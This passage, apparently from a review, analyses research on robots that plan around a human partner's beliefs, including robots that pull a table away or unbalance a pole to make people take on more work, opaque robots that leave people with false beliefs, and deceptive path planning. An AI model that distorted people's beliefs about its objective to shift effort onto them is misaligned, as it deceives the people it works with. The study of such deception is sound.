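One way to reduce this computation is to assume that the person has a single best estimate of θ_r rather than a full distribution. If the dynamics are also linear and the rewards quadratic, efficient methods exist for computing both the equilibria and the robot's plan. *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024) uses these methods to compute first the equilibria and then the plan, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the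 system. Losey and Sadigh suggest another simplification for future work, which is to model the person as trusting but shortsighted. The robot could then predict the person's behaviour without computing any equilibria.

Other methods produce only an approximate plan. Tian and colleagues train a neural network to predict how people's internal models change, rather than assuming a learning rule such as Bayes' rule. Exact dynamic programming is impractical with this network in the transition rule, so their robot learns what to do by trial and error in simulated interactions.

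Mun and colleagues also address the problem that a real robot cannot see the person's belief. Exact solvers for this kind of problem search through a tree of all the beliefs that might arise. Their robot instead keeps a set of weighted guesses about what the driver believes and plans as if the average were correct. This is fast enough to run on a real vehicle, but the robot has no reason to test what the driver believes, because it treats its own guess as certain.

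### Pushing a table

Losey and Sadigh tested the trusting model in a simulation with a linear-quadratic task. A robot and a person push a table along a line towards a goal one metre away. The table has position p and speed v, and each step lasts Δ = 0.5 seconds. With mass m = 0.5 kg and friction c = 1, the table moves according to

- p′ = p + Δ·v
- v′ = (1 − cΔ/m)·v + (Δ/m)·(u_r + u_h)

For these values, 1 − cΔ/m is zero, so the table keeps no momentum from one step to the next. Its speed depends only on how hard the two players pushed in the previous step.

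Each player's reward has two parts. After ten seconds, both lose the same amount if the table is away from the goal or still moving, and each also loses points for their own effort:

- R_r = −‖x_final‖² − θ_r·Δ·Σu_r²
- R_h = −‖x_final‖² − θ_h·Δ·Σu_h²

The robot's θ_r is close to 5 and the person's θ_h is close to 1. The person initially estimates θ_r to be between 0.05 and 0.15, so they underestimate the robot's weight on effort by a factor of about fifty.

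We can calculate by hand how much this mistake matters if we assume that both players choose all their forces at the start. This simplifies the paper's equilibrium, in which the players respond to the table's position as it moves. Each player then pushes in inverse proportion to their own θ. A person who knows that θ_r is 5 pushes five times as hard as the robot. A person who thinks it is 0.1 expects the robot to push ten times as hard as they do, and pushes less than an eighth as hard as the first person.

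The person corrects their estimate, θ̂, after every step:

θ̂′ = θ̂ − η·∇_θ |u_r*(θ) − u_r|

They compare the force they expected, u_r*(θ), with the force they saw, u_r, and change the estimate in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate. The learning rate, η, determines how much they change it. (The paper prints a plus sign before η, but it calls the rule gradient descent, which requires a minus.) The simulated people had learning rates of 0, 2.5, 5, 10 and 20, and people with each rate worked with a conservative robot, an optimistic robot and a robot that used the trusting model.

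The conservative and optimistic robots always pushed the table towards the goal, but the robot with the trusting model began by pulling it away. This took effort and moved the table the wrong way, but the person concluded that the robot would contribute little and began to push harder. The robot spent a smaller share of its effort pulling when the person learned faster, because faster learners needed less persuading.

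At every learning rate tested, the robot's total cost was lower with the trusting model than with either alternative, and the person's cost was lower too. In the plate task, by contrast, the robot gained by doing less, which left the person worse off. In the example interaction that Losey and Sadigh describe, the robot with the trusting model used more effort than the other two but still did better, because the table finished closest to the goal, which both players wanted.

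The other two robots did worse because they and the person together pushed too little. The conservative robot plans as if the person knew that θ_r is 5, so it leaves most of the work to them, but the person believes that θ_r is 0.1 and leaves most of the work to the robot. The optimistic robot makes a similar mistake, since it assumes that the person already believes whatever suits the robot best. Only the robot with the trusting model accounts for the person's actual belief and acts to change it.

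These savings depend on the person learning roughly as the robot predicts. When simulated people learned differently, the robot could do worse than either alternative.

### Did the pull inform or mislead?

Losey and Sadigh say that the pull misleads the person. A conservative robot would not pull, since every positive value of θ predicts a push towards the goal. But the person's estimate starts at 0.1 and the true value is 5, so the pull brings the estimate closer to the truth at first and creates a false belief about θ_r only if the estimate ends up above 5. Losey and Sadigh report that the estimate rose higher than with the other two robots, but this would also be true if it had stopped at 3, so it does not show that the estimate passed 5.

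The learning rule lets the person's estimate of θ_r overshoot the true value. A conservative robot with a θ_r of 5 stops raising the estimate at about 5, because the person's predictions are then correct. But if a robot pulls the table away, its force is below the person's prediction at any estimate, so the person keeps revising the estimate upwards for as long as the robot pulls.

The rule also limits how quickly this can happen. Taken literally, the rule uses the absolute error, so the size of each correction depends on how sharply the predicted force changes with θ, not on how wrong the prediction was. This sensitivity increases with the table's distance from the goal, so pulling the table away makes the person learn more from each later step. Under the squared error that Li and colleagues use, a stronger pull would also produce a larger correction immediately.

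A rough calculation with the simplified equilibrium assumes that θ_h is 1, that the table stays a metre from the goal for the whole trial, and that the robot always pushes less than the person expects. At a learning rate of 5, the one in the paper's example, the estimate rises from 0.1 to about 3.4. At 20, the fastest rate tested, it reaches about 5.9. These figures are not estimates of the actual result, because the distance varied in the simulation as the robot first pulled the table out and the robot and the person then pushed it in. But they suggest that a slow learner's estimate probably ends below the true value and that a fast learner's might slightly exceed it.

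Even a large overshoot would barely change what the person does. In the simplified game, someone certain that the robot will not push starts with only about 18 per cent more force than someone who knows that θ_r is 5. Almost all of the robot's influence comes from raising the person's estimate to 5, so it gains mainly by correcting a mistake, although the behaviour it uses to do this misrepresents how it would normally act.

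This favourable result depends heavily on the person's initial estimate of θ_r. Losey and Sadigh chose initial estimates far below θ_r to study people who underestimate the weight the robot gives to effort. A person who began with an accurate estimate would have had nothing to learn from the pull, and any change in their belief would have been an error. The plate task under the Boltzmann prior is close to this case, since the person correctly expects θ_r to be small.

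### Balancing a pendulum

In the second experiment, Losey and Sadigh tried a similar strategy with people. Ten volunteers aged 18 to 29 used a keyboard to move a simulated cart and balance a pole on it, while a virtual robot also pushed the cart. After practicing without the robot, they completed five trials with each of two strategies, and half started with each. In the conservative strategy, the robot always pushed in the direction that would bring the pole upright. In the strategy based on the trusting model, it pushed the other way at the start of the task and unbalanced the pole.

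Participants did more of the work when the robot unbalanced the pole. They were at the controls for a larger share of the time (t(9) = 4.8, p < 0.001), but the pole was upright for less of it (t(9) = 3.1, p < 0.05). They also rated both strategies on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What participants rated | Conservative | Unbalancing | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| They understood what the robot wanted | 5.45 | 5.05 | 0.38 |
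| The robot wanted to keep the pole upright | 5.60 | 3.45 | < 0.001 |
| They adapted to the robot over time | 3.75 | 5.10 | < 0.01 |

Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled people. Participants felt they understood the robot about equally well in both conditions, but in one condition they doubted that its goal was to have the pole upright, even though it was.

The second rating is weaker evidence than it looks, because the robot's reward was meant to keep the person involved as well as keep the pole upright. Losey and Sadigh connect the aim of involving the person to rehabilitation, where patients can come to rely too much on a robot's help. The rating combines two statements, that the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright and, scored in reverse, that its objective differed from the participant's. The second statement was true, so participants who correctly agreed with it lowered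 the score.

The survey statistics also overstate the amount of evidence. The tests have 19 degrees of freedom, as they would for twenty independent people, but there were only ten. The analysis seems to have counted each person's answers to the two statements as if they came from different people. The difference between 5.60 and 3.45 is large enough that it would probably still be significant in a stricter test, but the p-value should be higher.

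The increase in effort also does not show that anyone changed their mind about the robot. Participants with no view of its objective would still press the keys more often to correct a falling pole, as they might if a gust of wind had tipped it. To distinguish a change of belief from a reaction to the pole, the experimenters could have let the robot return to helping and checked whether people kept working harder than they had with the conservative robot. They could also have asked about the robot's objective during the trials and tested whether the participants who changed their answer were the ones who took over.

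The experiment also didn't test the planning method. The robot followed a rule that its designers wrote by hand, based on the kind of action that the trusting model had produced in the table simulation. It did not compute a belief or predict what anyone would conclude. The results show how people react to such an action, but not whether a robot could have found it by planning, or chosen a good moment to stop. And because no robot used the optimistic or the rational model, we can't tell from the study whether the trusting model describes people better than those models do.

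### A study with planned influence

Tian and colleagues came closer to testing the planning. They first recorded twelve people learning to steer a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam, and used the recordings to train their model of how people learn. Ten other people then steered the arm around four targets in a diamond pattern. Software made the arm drift in one direction, and the participants had to discover the drift and correct for it. In one condition they did this alone. In the other, the arm executed an equal mix of the participant's command and a command the robot had planned in order to change the participant's understanding of the drift.

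The robot began by exaggerating the drift. This made the path worse at first, but participants then gave commands closer to optimal than when they learned alone (F(1,19) = 12.9, p = 0.001). The robot in the table simulation also accepted a loss at the start to get better actions from the person later, but this time the robot found the strategy by planning with a model fitted to real people.

The person in this model is also trusting in a sense, because they assume that the arm adds no movement of its own and attribute all of the drift to its mechanics. But they are learning how the arm moves, and the robot aimed to make their understanding more accurate. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a robot can plan around a person's learning, but it does not show that a robot can do so when the person is inferring its objective or when the robot would benefit from the person being wrong.

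Participants in the planned condition did not report improving (p = 0.689) or understanding the arm better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice a difference, since each attempt lasted about a minute. People in the pendulum study also rated their understanding about the same whether or not the robot was trying to influence them. Both studies had only ten participants and could have missed a moderate effect, but neither provides evidence that people can tell when a robot is choosing its actions to change their beliefs.

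## When it pays to reveal, hide or distort the objective

A robot that plans around a trusting person may correct the person's mistaken belief, as in the table-pushing simulation, or create one, as in the plate task. The planning method is the same in both. The result depends on what the person believes at the start and how closely their objectives match.

Earlier research mostly assumed that a robot should make its purpose clear. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa called a robot's motion legible if it helps an observer tell early which goal the robot is heading for. Reaching along a bent path, for example, can do this. Huang and colleagues later extended the idea from a single goal to a whole objective, using chosen examples of driving. In both cases the person only watches, whereas Li and colleagues study a person who must also act on a belief that is still changing.

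### The price of a clear demonstration

Li and colleagues call this an intent demonstration game. One player, the informed player, knows everyone's objective. The others know their own objectives but have only an estimate, θ̂, of the informed player's θ. The paper counts costs instead of rewards, and at each step the informed player tries to keep down

ρ₁ × (task cost) + ρ₂ × ‖θ̂ − θ‖²

The first term is what the informed player would minimise anyway. The second grows with the error in the other player's estimate, so the informed player benefits from being understood. The designer chooses the terms' weights, ρ₁ and ρ₂. If ρ₂ is zero, the other player's belief matters only through its effect on what that player does, as it did for Losey and Sadigh's robot. If ρ₁ is zero, the informed player acts only to correct the other player's estimate.

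The other player behaves as a trusting person would, and plays the complete-information equilibrium that follows from their current estimate. After each step they correct the estimate by the same kind of rule as the simulated people who pushed the table, but with a squared error:

θ̂′ = θ̂ − α·∇_θ̂ ½‖u − π(x; θ̂)‖²

Here u is the action the informed player took, π(x; θ̂) is the action the learner expected in state x, and α is the learning rate.

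The first of the paper's two propositions gives conditions under which the informed player can drive the estimate to the truth exponentially fast. It assumes that the equilibrium strategy is linear, π(x; θ) = K_x·x + K_θ·θ, where K_θ describes how strongly the objective shows in the action. If the informed player acts as the equilibrium prescribes for its true θ, the error after one step is

θ̂′ − θ = (I − α·K_θᵀK_θ)(θ̂ − θ)

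The error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step if the largest singular value of the matrix in the first brackets is below 1. If θ is a single number, K_θ is 0.5 and α is 0.4, the factor is 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9, so about 35 per cent of the original error remains after ten steps.

The proposition also requires the action at every step to reveal every part of θ. A robot that only chooses how hard to push cannot meet this requirement if its objective has two unknown weights, because many pairs of weights would produce the same push. Li and colleagues call the requirement strong and say demonstration can work without it.

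The proof's "teaching policy" is the equilibrium strategy for the true θ, which a conservative robot plays. So the proposition describes how quickly a trusting person learns from a robot that makes no effort to teach. A robot that tries to teach can be faster. In the example with one number, it could remove the whole error in a single step by departing from the expected action by (θ − θ̂)/(α·K_θ), ten times as far as a conservative robot would. Efficient teaching therefore looks like exaggeration, which is a drawback when large actions take effort.

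The simulations show this trade-off. In one, two robot arms have to lift a pot by its two handles. The left arm knows which handle it will take, but the right arm initially expects the left arm to reach for the middle. Even a small weight on ρ₂ made the right arm learn faster than it did when the left arm played the equilibrium strategy. With a larger weight, the left arm exaggerated its movement and the right arm went straight to the other handle. In another simulation, a human pilot and an autopilot land a spacecraft together, and only the pilot knows the landing target, which moves from 25 to 50 partway through. The pilot's strategy did not anticipate the change, but it still conveyed the new target faster than equilibrium play did, because it responds at each step to the gap between the autopilot's estimate and the current target.

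### Gaining from someone who is already right

In the second proposition, ρ₂ is zero and the other players start with the correct estimate, so the informed player has nothing to teach them and gets no reward for teaching. Even so, Li and colleagues prove that under a mild condition that player can do strictly better than in the complete-information game.

The proof has two steps. First, the informed player can always play its equilibrium strategy. The others then see the actions they expected, so they never revise their estimate and they reply as they would in equilibrium. The informed player's best plan therefore has a cost no higher than that of the equilibrium. Second, suppose that at some time t the gradient of its remaining cost with respect to its own actions from t onwards is nonzero at the equilibrium actions. Then a small change to those actions lowers the cost, so the equilibrium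 strategy is not its best plan.

This gradient can be nonzero even though no player in a Nash equilibrium can gain by changing strategy alone. The definition of equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed, but these players change theirs when their estimate changes. The informed player's action therefore has an additional effect, through the estimate, that the equilibrium did not take into account. The gradient condition holds when the informed player can benefit from this effect.

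A small example shows why the condition is easy to meet. Suppose that departing from the equilibrium action by an amount d directly increases the informed player's loss by d², while the resulting change in the other player's belief reduces that loss by 0.4d. For small d, the reduction is larger than the increase. The best departure is 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the loss and removes 0.08. A small departure adds little because the equilibrium action is at the minimum of the informed player's own loss curve, where the curve is nearly flat.

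Li and colleagues name the proposition "Strategic Intent Demonstration", but the informed player can improve on the equilibrium strategy only by making the others' estimate of its intent wrong, as it did in the plate task. The others begin with the correct estimate, and as long as they keep it, the equilibrium strategy is the best reply to them.

The proposition also depends on people continuing to update their estimate of the robot's objective, θ, even when it is already correct. A single best estimate does not include how sure the person is, so one strange action shifts it as easily after many interactions as at the start. A person who held a full probability distribution and was certain of θ would attribute the strange action to something else. Telling people the robot's objective in advance would therefore protect them only if they trusted what they had been told more than what they saw.

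If the players share a single cost function and their equilibrium is the best they could do together, the gradient is zero, because no false belief can improve on the best joint plan. Distortion helps a player only because the players want different things, even if they disagree just about who does the carrying.

In a simulation of three vehicles, Li and colleagues report evidence that teaching lowers the informed player's cost. A human driver leads two autonomous cars towards a lane that only the driver knows. For every target lane they tried, the driver's cost was closer to the complete-information cost with ρ₂ at zero than when the driver played the equilibrium strategy and let the cars learn by themselves. This result shows that planning around the cars' learning helps when the cars start out uncertain, but it does not test the second proposition, which concerns cars that already know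 the lane.

### Leaving a mistake alone

The fourth simulation tests what an informed player does about its partner's false belief when it isn't rewarded for correcting it. A human and a robot move a table, and the human wants it to reach a particular angle with as little effort as possible. The table starts at 0.6 radians (about 35 degrees). The robot does not know the desired angle, and its belief is centred on 0.1 radians. The human wants 1.1 radians (about 63 degrees) in one version and 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) in the other.

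When the human wanted the table at an angle of 1.1, they guided the robot's belief towards the truth. When they wanted 0.3, the robot's belief approached the truth more slowly than under the equilibrium strategy. In both cases the human's cost was lower and the table reached the desired angle sooner. Li and colleagues explain that in the 0.3 case the table was already close to the target, so the human saved effort by finishing the task instead of correcting the robot.

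The starting values suggest another reason. A robot that believes the target is 0.1 turns the table down from 0.6. If the target is 0.3, this is the right direction, and the robot may even push harder than a well-informed robot would, saving the human some work. If the target is 1.1, it is the wrong direction. The mistake could therefore have helped in one version of the simulation and hurt in the other. The versions differed in the distance to the target, the size of the robot's error and the direction of its push, so the simulation cannot show which of these mattered. In either case, the human corrected the robot only when the correction was worthwhile.

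In three of the four simulations (the spacecraft, the table and the vehicles), the informed player is a simulated human and the learner is a machine. The mathematics is the same if the roles are swapped, but the assumptions are not equally plausible. Engineers know how a robot updates its estimate because they wrote the rule, whereas they have to guess the rule a person follows. However, these simulated humans solve a planning problem over the robot's beliefs that real people may not solve. Li and colleagues ran the method on real robot arms for the pot task, where it produced each action within a tenth of a second, but none of the four tasks involved human participants.

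### When both want the same thing

If a robot and a person receive the same reward, the robot has no reason to give the person a false belief, but it may still have a reason not to correct one. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* examines this case when the person does not know the robot's type, which describes what the robot can do. A "capable" robot can reach any block on a table, while a "confused" robot can reach only the near ones.

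The paper defines opacity by the person's belief at the end of the task:

- A start is **fully opaque** if the person's final belief is the same for every type of robot, whatever the person does.
- A start is **rationally opaque** if the final belief is the same for every type as long as the person acts optimally.

A start consists of the initial state and the person's initial belief. The second definition is weaker because a person who does something unexpected may provoke a capable robot into showing what it can do.

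To find the best behaviour, the researchers compute the value of each state s and belief b from the values of those that can follow:

V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σᵢ b(θᵢ)·V(sᵢ′, bᵢ′)

The first term is the reward in the current state. In the second, sᵢ′ and bᵢ′ are the next state and belief if the robot is of type i, and b(θᵢ) is the probability the person assigns to that type. The maximum is over the person's action and one action for each type of robot. Since the person and the robot receive the same reward, a single maximisation can choose all these actions together. This removes the circularity of the rational model, provided that the players choose the same solution when there are several.

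The researchers illustrate opacity with a robot and a person who move together along a line from 0 to 2. The pair earns 1 point for ending at 0, where the nearer block is, and 2 points for ending at 2. They start at 0.6 and have five steps. At each step the person can move the pair by 0.2 in either direction or stay still. A capable robot adds 0.1 in either direction, but a confused one can only subtract 0.1. The person thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the robot is capable.

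In the published solution, both types of robot move left at every step whatever the person does, so this start is fully opaque. The person and robot together collect 1 point. Starting from 1.0 is rationally opaque because both types move left with an optimal person, but a capable robot turns back towards the better block if the person moves right.

A hand calculation suggests that the person would do better to find out. Suppose the person moves right on the first step and a capable robot does the same. The pair is then at 0.9, and four more steps of 0.3 take it to the far block. If the robot is confused, the pair is at 0.7, and it still has time to go back to the near block. A person who can tell the types apart after one step therefore expects

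0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

compared with 1 for going left from the start. Looking costs nothing here because only the final position counts, so the same argument works for any chance, however small, that the robot is capable.

The published solution must therefore assume that the person learns slowly. The paper does not give the learning rate for this example, but it reports that a person who saw a capable robot head for the far block, starting from 1.0, ended with a belief of only 0.4 that it was capable. A confused robot cannot move right, so a person using Bayes' rule would have been certain after the first such move. If the belief rises or falls by a fixed amount at each step, as in the paper's later simulations, working through the recursion by hand shows that revealing is worthwhile only if that amount is above about 0.35. With a slower learner, the pair would have to keep moving right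 while the person still thought the robot was probably confused, and from there a confused robot could no longer get back in time.

Both types always move left in this example, so their movements carry no information, and a person using Bayes' rule would keep the initial probability of 0.2. The simulated person instead treats every move to the left as evidence of confusion and ends at 0. If the robot was capable, the person is now certain of something false, although the robot gained nothing from misleading them. Whether it owes them a correction is a separate question from whether correcting them would raise the score.

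### Short tasks and slow learners

The researchers then varied the length of the task and the speed of learning, using a version of the line task and a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table. They solved each game from every starting state and belief. The proportion of starts with an opaque solution fell with longer tasks and faster learning, and rose when the simulated person forgot everything after each step.

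Some starts remained opaque in very short tasks even when the person used Bayes' rule and could identify the robot from one revealing action. In the line task, for example, a pair that starts at 0.6 with four steps instead of five can get no further than 1.8, even if the robot is capable. The far block is out of reach, so finding out what the robot can do would not help.

When a robot and a person share rewards, hiding the robot's type helps only because the robot has to communicate through the same actions it uses to do the task. Revealing its type therefore takes some time and effort away from the task. If the robot could display its type on a screen without using time or effort, it would have no reason to hide it in any of these games, because the person can always ignore information that doesn't help.

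### People working with opaque robots

Two experiments with 43 people in total compared an opaque robot with a transparent one. In the first, 30 people shared control of a simulated car with the robot while passing another vehicle, turning and parking. The researchers had recruited 44 people online and kept those who passed a comprehension check and finished. Each person completed 12 drives of three steps each. The human-robot pairs scored higher with the opaque robot overall (t(179) = 2.62, p < 0.05), in passing (t(59) = 2.37) and in turning (t(59) = 3.33). The paper reports no significant difference for parking alone.

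In the second experiment, 13 people each built eight towers with a robot arm. Each tower had six blocks, which the person and the robot took turns adding. They gained 0.5 points whenever they picked the same block and lost 0.5 when they picked different ones. Each tall block added 0.1 points. A capable robot could pick up any block, but a confused one could lift only the small ones. After each tower, the person said which type of robot they thought it was.

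| Result with the robot arm | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses about the robot's type | 48% | 75% |
| Score | Higher (p < 0.001) | Lower |
| Preference | No clear difference (p = 0.63) | No clear difference |

People working with the opaque robot identified its type no better than chance, but they still built better towers. The online participants had no clear preference between the opaque and transparent robots (p = 0.29). The researchers suggest that people may have liked both the opaque robot's higher scores and the transparent robot's openness, and that these preferences offset each other. Most people may instead have noticed little difference between the robots.

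The scoring rules explain the result even if people learn quickly. Leaving aside the colours of the blocks, a pair that always uses small blocks gains 0.5 in each of three rounds, or 1.5 in total. If the person instead tries a tall block first, suppose they learn the robot's type at once. With a capable robot, both then use tall blocks throughout and gain 0.7 a round, or 2.1 in total. With a confused robot, they lose 0.4 in the first round and then gain 0.5 twice, for a total of 0.6. Since the two types were equally common, the average is 1.35, which is less than 1.5. Over n rounds, trying a tall block first gains 0.6n − 0.45 on average and always using small blocks gains 0.5n, so trying a tall block first scores higher on average from five rounds onwards. A tower of ten blocks should therefore have favoured the transparent robot, at least with people who learn that quickly. The experiment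 did not include longer towers, which would have been a much stronger test of the theory.

The comparison also favoured opacity because the two robots maximised different rewards. The researchers gave the transparent robot a bonus for revealing its type. The opaque robot maximised the score alone, and the researchers chose tasks in which that meant being opaque. If people behave roughly as the model assumes, the robot with the bonus has to score lower. The experiments therefore support the model's account of how people respond in short tasks, but they do not show that opaque robots are better partners in general. The statistical tests also treat repeated trials by the same person as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate.

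### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, keeping its type private can only help the informed player on average, because the player can still use the strategy it would use if its type were known. That strategy guarantees it the full-information value whatever the opponent does. The opponents studied in such games are rational, not trusting, so the informed player can leave them uncertain but cannot mislead them on average.

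An informed player can also choose how long to leave its opponent uncertain. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, consider a player with one of two types, which differ in what they can do. They show that any equilibrium of the kind they study has two phases. In the first, both types move identically, so the opponent learns nothing. The informed player's only decision about secrecy is when to end this phase. In the second, the types move differently, so the opponent identifies the true one at once and the rest is a complete-information game.

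Milzman and Maity's example is a chase lasting ten time units. The evader is better at moving along one of two axes, and the pursuer does not know which. To hide its type, the evader has to forgo its strength and move in a way that the other type could match. The pursuer is much more powerful at the start, but its control fades while the evader's grows, with the change centred on time 5. In all four versions they tried, the evader did best by hiding its type for a while and then revealing it. The more abrupt the change in power, the closer the best time to reveal it was to time 5. A strong pursuer could make good use of the information, but once the pursuer is weak, the evader gains more from using its strength openly than from keeping it secret.

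These solutions are candidates for an equilibrium, but Milzman and Maity do not establish when an equilibrium exists. They also have the evader choose its strategy before it learns its own type, and they have not yet examined whether it would prefer to abandon that strategy once it knows.

An agent can sometimes hide its objective even when its two types act differently. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who knows which of several sites is valuable and an attacker who does not. At each step, the defender sends resources to one site while the attacker moves across a grid and watches. Sending resources to a decoy adds none to the real site, but it may delay the attack.

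In their worked example there are two sites, and the attacker initially gives Site 0 a probability of 0.2. If Site 0 is the real one, the defender begins by reinforcing it with a probability of 0.71 and sends the first resources to the decoy otherwise. If Site 1 is real, the defender begins at Site 0 with a probability of 0.16. An attacker who sees resources go to Site 0 therefore raises its probability from 0.2 to

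(0.2 × 0.71) / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) = 0.53

After that, both types of defender keep reinforcing Site 0 until the attacker reaches a fork, so the attacker's belief does not change. At the fork, the defender's expected payoff is about −9.6 whichever way the attacker turns. The defender chose the first probabilities to bring the attacker's belief to the point where the attacker has no reason to prefer either direction.

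The defender's expected payoff over the whole game is −16.68. It would be −20.6 if the attacker knew the real site, so secrecy reduces the defender's loss by 19 per cent. Pan and colleagues also tested other strategies for each side. An attacker that ignored the defender and took the shortest path to the likelier site did exactly as well as the equilibrium attacker. The defender's behaviour still shifts the attacker's belief from 0.2 to 0.53, but the attacker cannot use this information to improve its result.

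### Who gains from deceiving a careful observer

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, study an attacker who has one of two goals and reveals something about it with every move. The defender divides resources between the goals and tries to put as many as possible at the true one. In the equilibrium they derive, an attacker whose goal is the more likely one gains nothing by hiding it.

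The defender achieves this by protecting the likelier goal, each time the attacker moves, with a probability equal to the attacker's new progress towards that goal divided by the length of the move. The resources the defender can place during a move are proportional to its length, so the expected amount placed at the likelier goal equals the new progress. Over the whole path, these amounts add up to the initial distance to the goal, however much the attacker wanders. An attacker with the likelier goal therefore fares the same as if the defender had known the goal from the start.

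That attacker therefore loses nothing by taking a detour either, and in equilibrium its detours protect the other type. In one example, the likelier goal has a probability of 0.6 and is 15 steps away. An attacker with that goal leaves the other type's path early with probability 1/3 and stays on it longer with probability 2/3. Along the shared stretch, the two goals are then equally likely (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 for the first and 0.4 for the second), so the defender cannot tell which one the attacker has. The attacker's average cost is 11.4. The likelier type's cost is still 15, so the less likely type's cost must be only 6.

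Rostobaya and colleagues compared these equilibrium paths with two older forms of deceptive motion by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa. One exaggerates a movement towards the wrong goal, and the other keeps the observer undecided for as long as possible. Both assume a trusting observer, in the sense used here, who expects the attacker to move efficiently. On 200 random grids at each obstacle density, both did worse against the equilibrium defender than the equilibrium paths did. Staying ambiguous worked better than exaggerating. On some maps the best plan was to go straight to the goal because the layout left no useful way to deceive the defender.

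The comparison also gives a rough idea of how much the observer loses by trusting the attacker. In the example above, a defender who inferred the goal by assuming efficient motion placed an average of 11 units at the true goal, compared with 11.4 for the equilibrium defender. The two did equally well on maps without obstacles. However, the attacker in this test was not planning against a trusting defender, and an attacker that did so could have gained more. Both players were simulated, as in the other two papers on opposed rewards.

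A person and a household robot are seldom opponents in this sense, but they also seldom share a reward completely. Most of their interactions fall in between. Neither general argument applies to these mixed cases, and information the person has may help or hurt the robot. The table places the mixed cases between the two extremes.

| Rewards | What pays | Under what conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
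| Shared | Revealing | The task is long enough and the person learns quickly | Towers of ten or more blocks, by hand calculation |
| Shared | Hiding | The task is short or the person learns slowly | Three-step drives and six-block towers |
| Mixed | Revealing | The other player's mistake makes them work against the informed player, or do too little | Table at 1.1 radians |
| Mixed | Leaving a mistake alone | Correcting it would cost more than it saves, or the mistake is useful | Table at 0.3 radians |
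| Mixed | Distorting | The person is trusting, and a correct belief would leave more of the work to the robot | Plate task |
| Opposed | Hiding, then revealing | The opponent's ability to use the information fades | Chase |
| Opposed | Mixing true and false signals | The opponent has to commit itself before it can be sure | Defence of two sites |

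## When the person does not learn as the robot assumes

A robot can gain by revealing, hiding or distorting its objective only if it correctly predicts how the person will learn. In the table-pushing simulation, the robot pulled the table away from its goal because it expected the person to raise their estimate of θ_r and push harder. Losey and Sadigh also paired this robot with simulated people who do not learn in this way. A "Fixed" person never changes their initial estimate of θ_r and plays the equilibrium that follows from it. A "Predict" person assumes the robot will repeat its last action for several steps and chooses their action based on that.

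The robot treated both as trusting learners, with an assumed learning rate of 5, 10 or 20, and could do worse than either the conservative or the optimistic robot. Losey and Sadigh plot the costs at each rate without giving the values, but they report that the robot did less badly when it assumed a faster learner.

### What a wasted pull costs

With a Fixed person, the robot's pull wastes effort and moves the table further from the goal. The robot then eases off, because it works out the person's estimate from the assumed learning rule and expects help that the person doesn't give. A Predict person pushes harder during the pull because they expect more pulling, but slackens as soon as the robot starts to push.

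A hand calculation in the earlier simplified game shows how the losses grow. The person initially estimates θ_r to be 0.1, when it is really 5. The robot starts with one or more pulls of 0.1 newtons. Either the person learns the true θ_r right after the last pull, or they learn nothing and the robot does the rest of the work as well as it can.

| Pulls | Robot's cost if the person learns | Robot's cost if they do not | Chance of learning at which pulling breaks even |
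|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.29 | – |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 67% |

One pull is worth trying even if the person probably won't respond, but four are worth it only if a response is likely. The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of pulling, since a real learner would also learn something from a robot that never pulled. It still explains why Losey and Sadigh advise a robot that is unsure whether a person is trusting to start by assuming a high learning rate, because it will then pull only briefly.

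### The wrong speed and the wrong starting point

If the person learns slowly, a robot that follows this advice will stop pulling before they are convinced. This matters little in the table task. In the simplified game, someone whose estimate has risen from 0.1 to only 1 pushes about five times as hard as before, and 62 per cent as hard as someone who knows that θ_r is 5. In the plate task, partial learning does not help if the person's estimate is still below 1/3.

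Some people may ignore small surprises. Tian and colleagues simulated "threshold" learners, who revise their understanding of a machine only when the evidence for a change is strong enough. In all but one of the teaching simulations, the robot stopped intervening once the person understood the machine well enough. The exception was a threshold learner steering a robot arm, whose remaining errors were too small to learn from but still lowered the robot's reward, so the robot kept intervening. A robot that expected a fast learner and sent only weak signals would teach a threshold learner nothing.

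The robot can also be wrong about the person's initial belief. In the first worked example of the plate task, one trip with a single plate raised the person's probability of a large penalty on carrying from 0.30 to 0.63. Someone who starts at 0.05 and reasons in the same way reaches only 0.17 after one trip, 0.46 after two and 0.77 after three. A robot that assumed 0.30 would expect their help two trips too early, and the task may be over before they are ready to help.

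### People who avoid risk

Even if the robot knows exactly what a person believes, it can mispredict what they will do. The conservative, optimistic, rational and trusting models all assume that people maximise their expected reward. To allow for mistakes, robots often use the exponential rule that Baker and colleagues used, which roboticists call noisily rational. Under this rule, the best action is at least as likely as any other.

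Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, replaced this rule with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities before they choose. A gain of R counts as R^α, with α between 0 and 1, so each extra point counts for less than the last. Losses follow a similar formula, with a multiplier λ that is above 1 for people who mind losing more than they enjoy winning. A probability p counts as

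w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ between 0 and 1, this inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. The person still chooses noisily, but based on the distorted values.

In one study, 50 people said which of two towers of cups they would build with a robot arm. A stable tower would earn 20 points. An unstable one would earn 105 if it stood, but it collapsed four times in five, so it averaged 21. A noisily rational model can predict that at most half of people will choose the stable tower, because its expected reward is lower. Most people chose it. Prospect theory can account for this choice. If rewards are raised to the power α = 0.5 and probabilities are left undistorted, the stable tower is valued at 4.5 and the unstable one at 2.0.

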